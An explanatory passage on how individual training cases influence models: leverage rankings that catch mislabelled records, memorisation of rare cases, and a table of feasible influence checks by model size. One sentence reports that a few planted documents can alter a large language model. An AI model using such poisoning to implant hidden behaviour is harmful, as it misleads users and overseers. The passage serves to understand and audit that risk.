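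In the same work, Li and colleagues ranked the training cases by leverage, which they calculated from the network's features. The top 20% contained 94.1% of the labels corrupted for the test, whereas a random 20% would contain about 20% of them. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which records a doctor should recheck first.

### Why networks memorise rare cases

Depending heavily on individual training cases can help a network classify new ones. In 2020, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang measured memorisation as how much including a case in the training data raises the probability that the network gets that case right. They estimated this by training thousands of networks on random parts of the data. Many of the memorised pictures were unusual or wrongly labelled, but removing memorised pictures from the training data reduced accuracy on new pictures more than removing the same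 number at random.

Learning from single examples can improve accuracy when many kinds of case are individually rare but common in total. Suppose 1,000 rare conditions each affect one patient in 20,000, so together they affect 5% of patients. In a training set of 20,000 patients, each condition has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. A model that ignores isolated cases gets all these patients wrong, while one that learns from a single example could get up to 63% of them right, which would raise its overall accuracy by about three percentage points.

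A deep network may memorise both a rare condition and a recording error that occurs only once, because it cannot distinguish between them. A regression with ten parameters cannot memorise 1,000 exceptions, which protects it from isolated errors but also prevents it from learning rare conditions. Someone can also use a few training cases to influence a model deliberately. In 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that a small number of planted documents can alter a large language model.

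### What a developer can check at each size

The practical options depend mostly on how long training takes and who holds the training data.

| Model | Feasible check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with ten parameters | Delete each case and refit; greedy search for influential groups | No guarantee of finding the worst group |
| Network that trains in minutes or hours | Retrain without a suspect group, using several seeds; MAGIC for selected predictions | Too expensive for every case |
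| Fine-tuned language model | MAGIC on the fine-tuning data | Ignores the original training text |
| Language model trained from scratch | Remove a category of text and retrain a smaller model; use influence scores and keyword search to find leads | Results may differ at full size |
| Model on a supplier's server | None that depends on the training data | The supplier must run the checks |

For the readmission regression, removing the most influential 1% of 60,000 discharges one by one takes 600 refits, or a minute if each takes a tenth of a second. If the network takes an hour to train, MAGIC needs three to five hours to explain one patient's forecast. Testing whether the network depends on one ward's records would take 20 hours, for ten training runs with the ward and ten without it. The ward test is often more useful because it shows how the training method responds to the missing data,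 not just how one network does.
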